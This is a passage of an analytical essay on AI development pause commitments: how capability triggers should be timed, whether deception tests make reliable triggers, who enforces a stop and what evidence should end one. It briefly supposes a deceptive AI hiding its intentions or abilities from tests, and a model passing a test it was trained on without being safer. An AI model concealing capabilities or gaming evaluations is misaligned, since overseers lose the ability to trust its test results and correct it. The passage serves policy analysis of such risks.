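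In Gan's scenario, adding a trigger can lower the probability of catastrophe from 58 percent, under the constant safety share described earlier, to 52 percent for the same loss to customers. The laboratory devotes 26 percent of its compute to safety until capability has covered three tenths of the distance to the end of the takeoff, then returns to 5 percent. The probability is 55 percent if the change comes after one twentieth of the distance, and 57 percent if it comes after nine tenths.

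Such a rule works only if outsiders can see when its trigger has been met. Gan's version requires an observable capability milestone and a way to tell safety research, capability research and customer services apart. A promise to stop "if the system becomes dangerous" would let the developer decide what counts as dangerous, probably when it had the most to lose by stopping.

The trigger also has to fire early enough. In a hypothetical case, a dangerous ability doubles every four months, and a complete stop takes nine months after a failed test. The ability grows almost fivefold in that time, so the trigger has to be set at about a fifth of the dangerous level. If the stop took only three months, the trigger could be set at three fifths. A slower response requires a lower trigger, which will stop more harmless systems and reduce support for the rule. Secrecy makes the timing worse. According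 to the LessWrong proposal, when everyone hides their progress, a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to act.

A test for bad intentions is an especially doubtful trigger for changing plans, because Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether a deceptive AI would give itself away. Suppose the laboratory starts with open training and switches to confinement if a test detects deception, and the test gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time if Goertzel is right. With equal weight on the two views, this plan is better than confinement from the start only if the test catches the deception at least 85 percent of the time when Bostrom is right, and early enough for the switch to work fully. A test of what a system can do is a somewhat safer trigger, although a deceptive system might also hide its abilities.

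Somebody then has to carry out the stop. OpenAI's staff overrode an alert before the Hugging Face attack, which is a reason to leave the decision to an automatic shutdown or to an outsider with legal power. Because Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, there is also reason to bind all the leading developers at once, with inspections so that each can see whether the others have stopped.

Finally, the commitment should state what evidence would end the stop. Otherwise, developers may refuse to sign because they fear a permanent ban, or they may resume once the pressure becomes too great. A useful condition would require the developer to fix the fault and then pass a new test it could not have trained for, because a model trained on the old test might pass it without being any safer.
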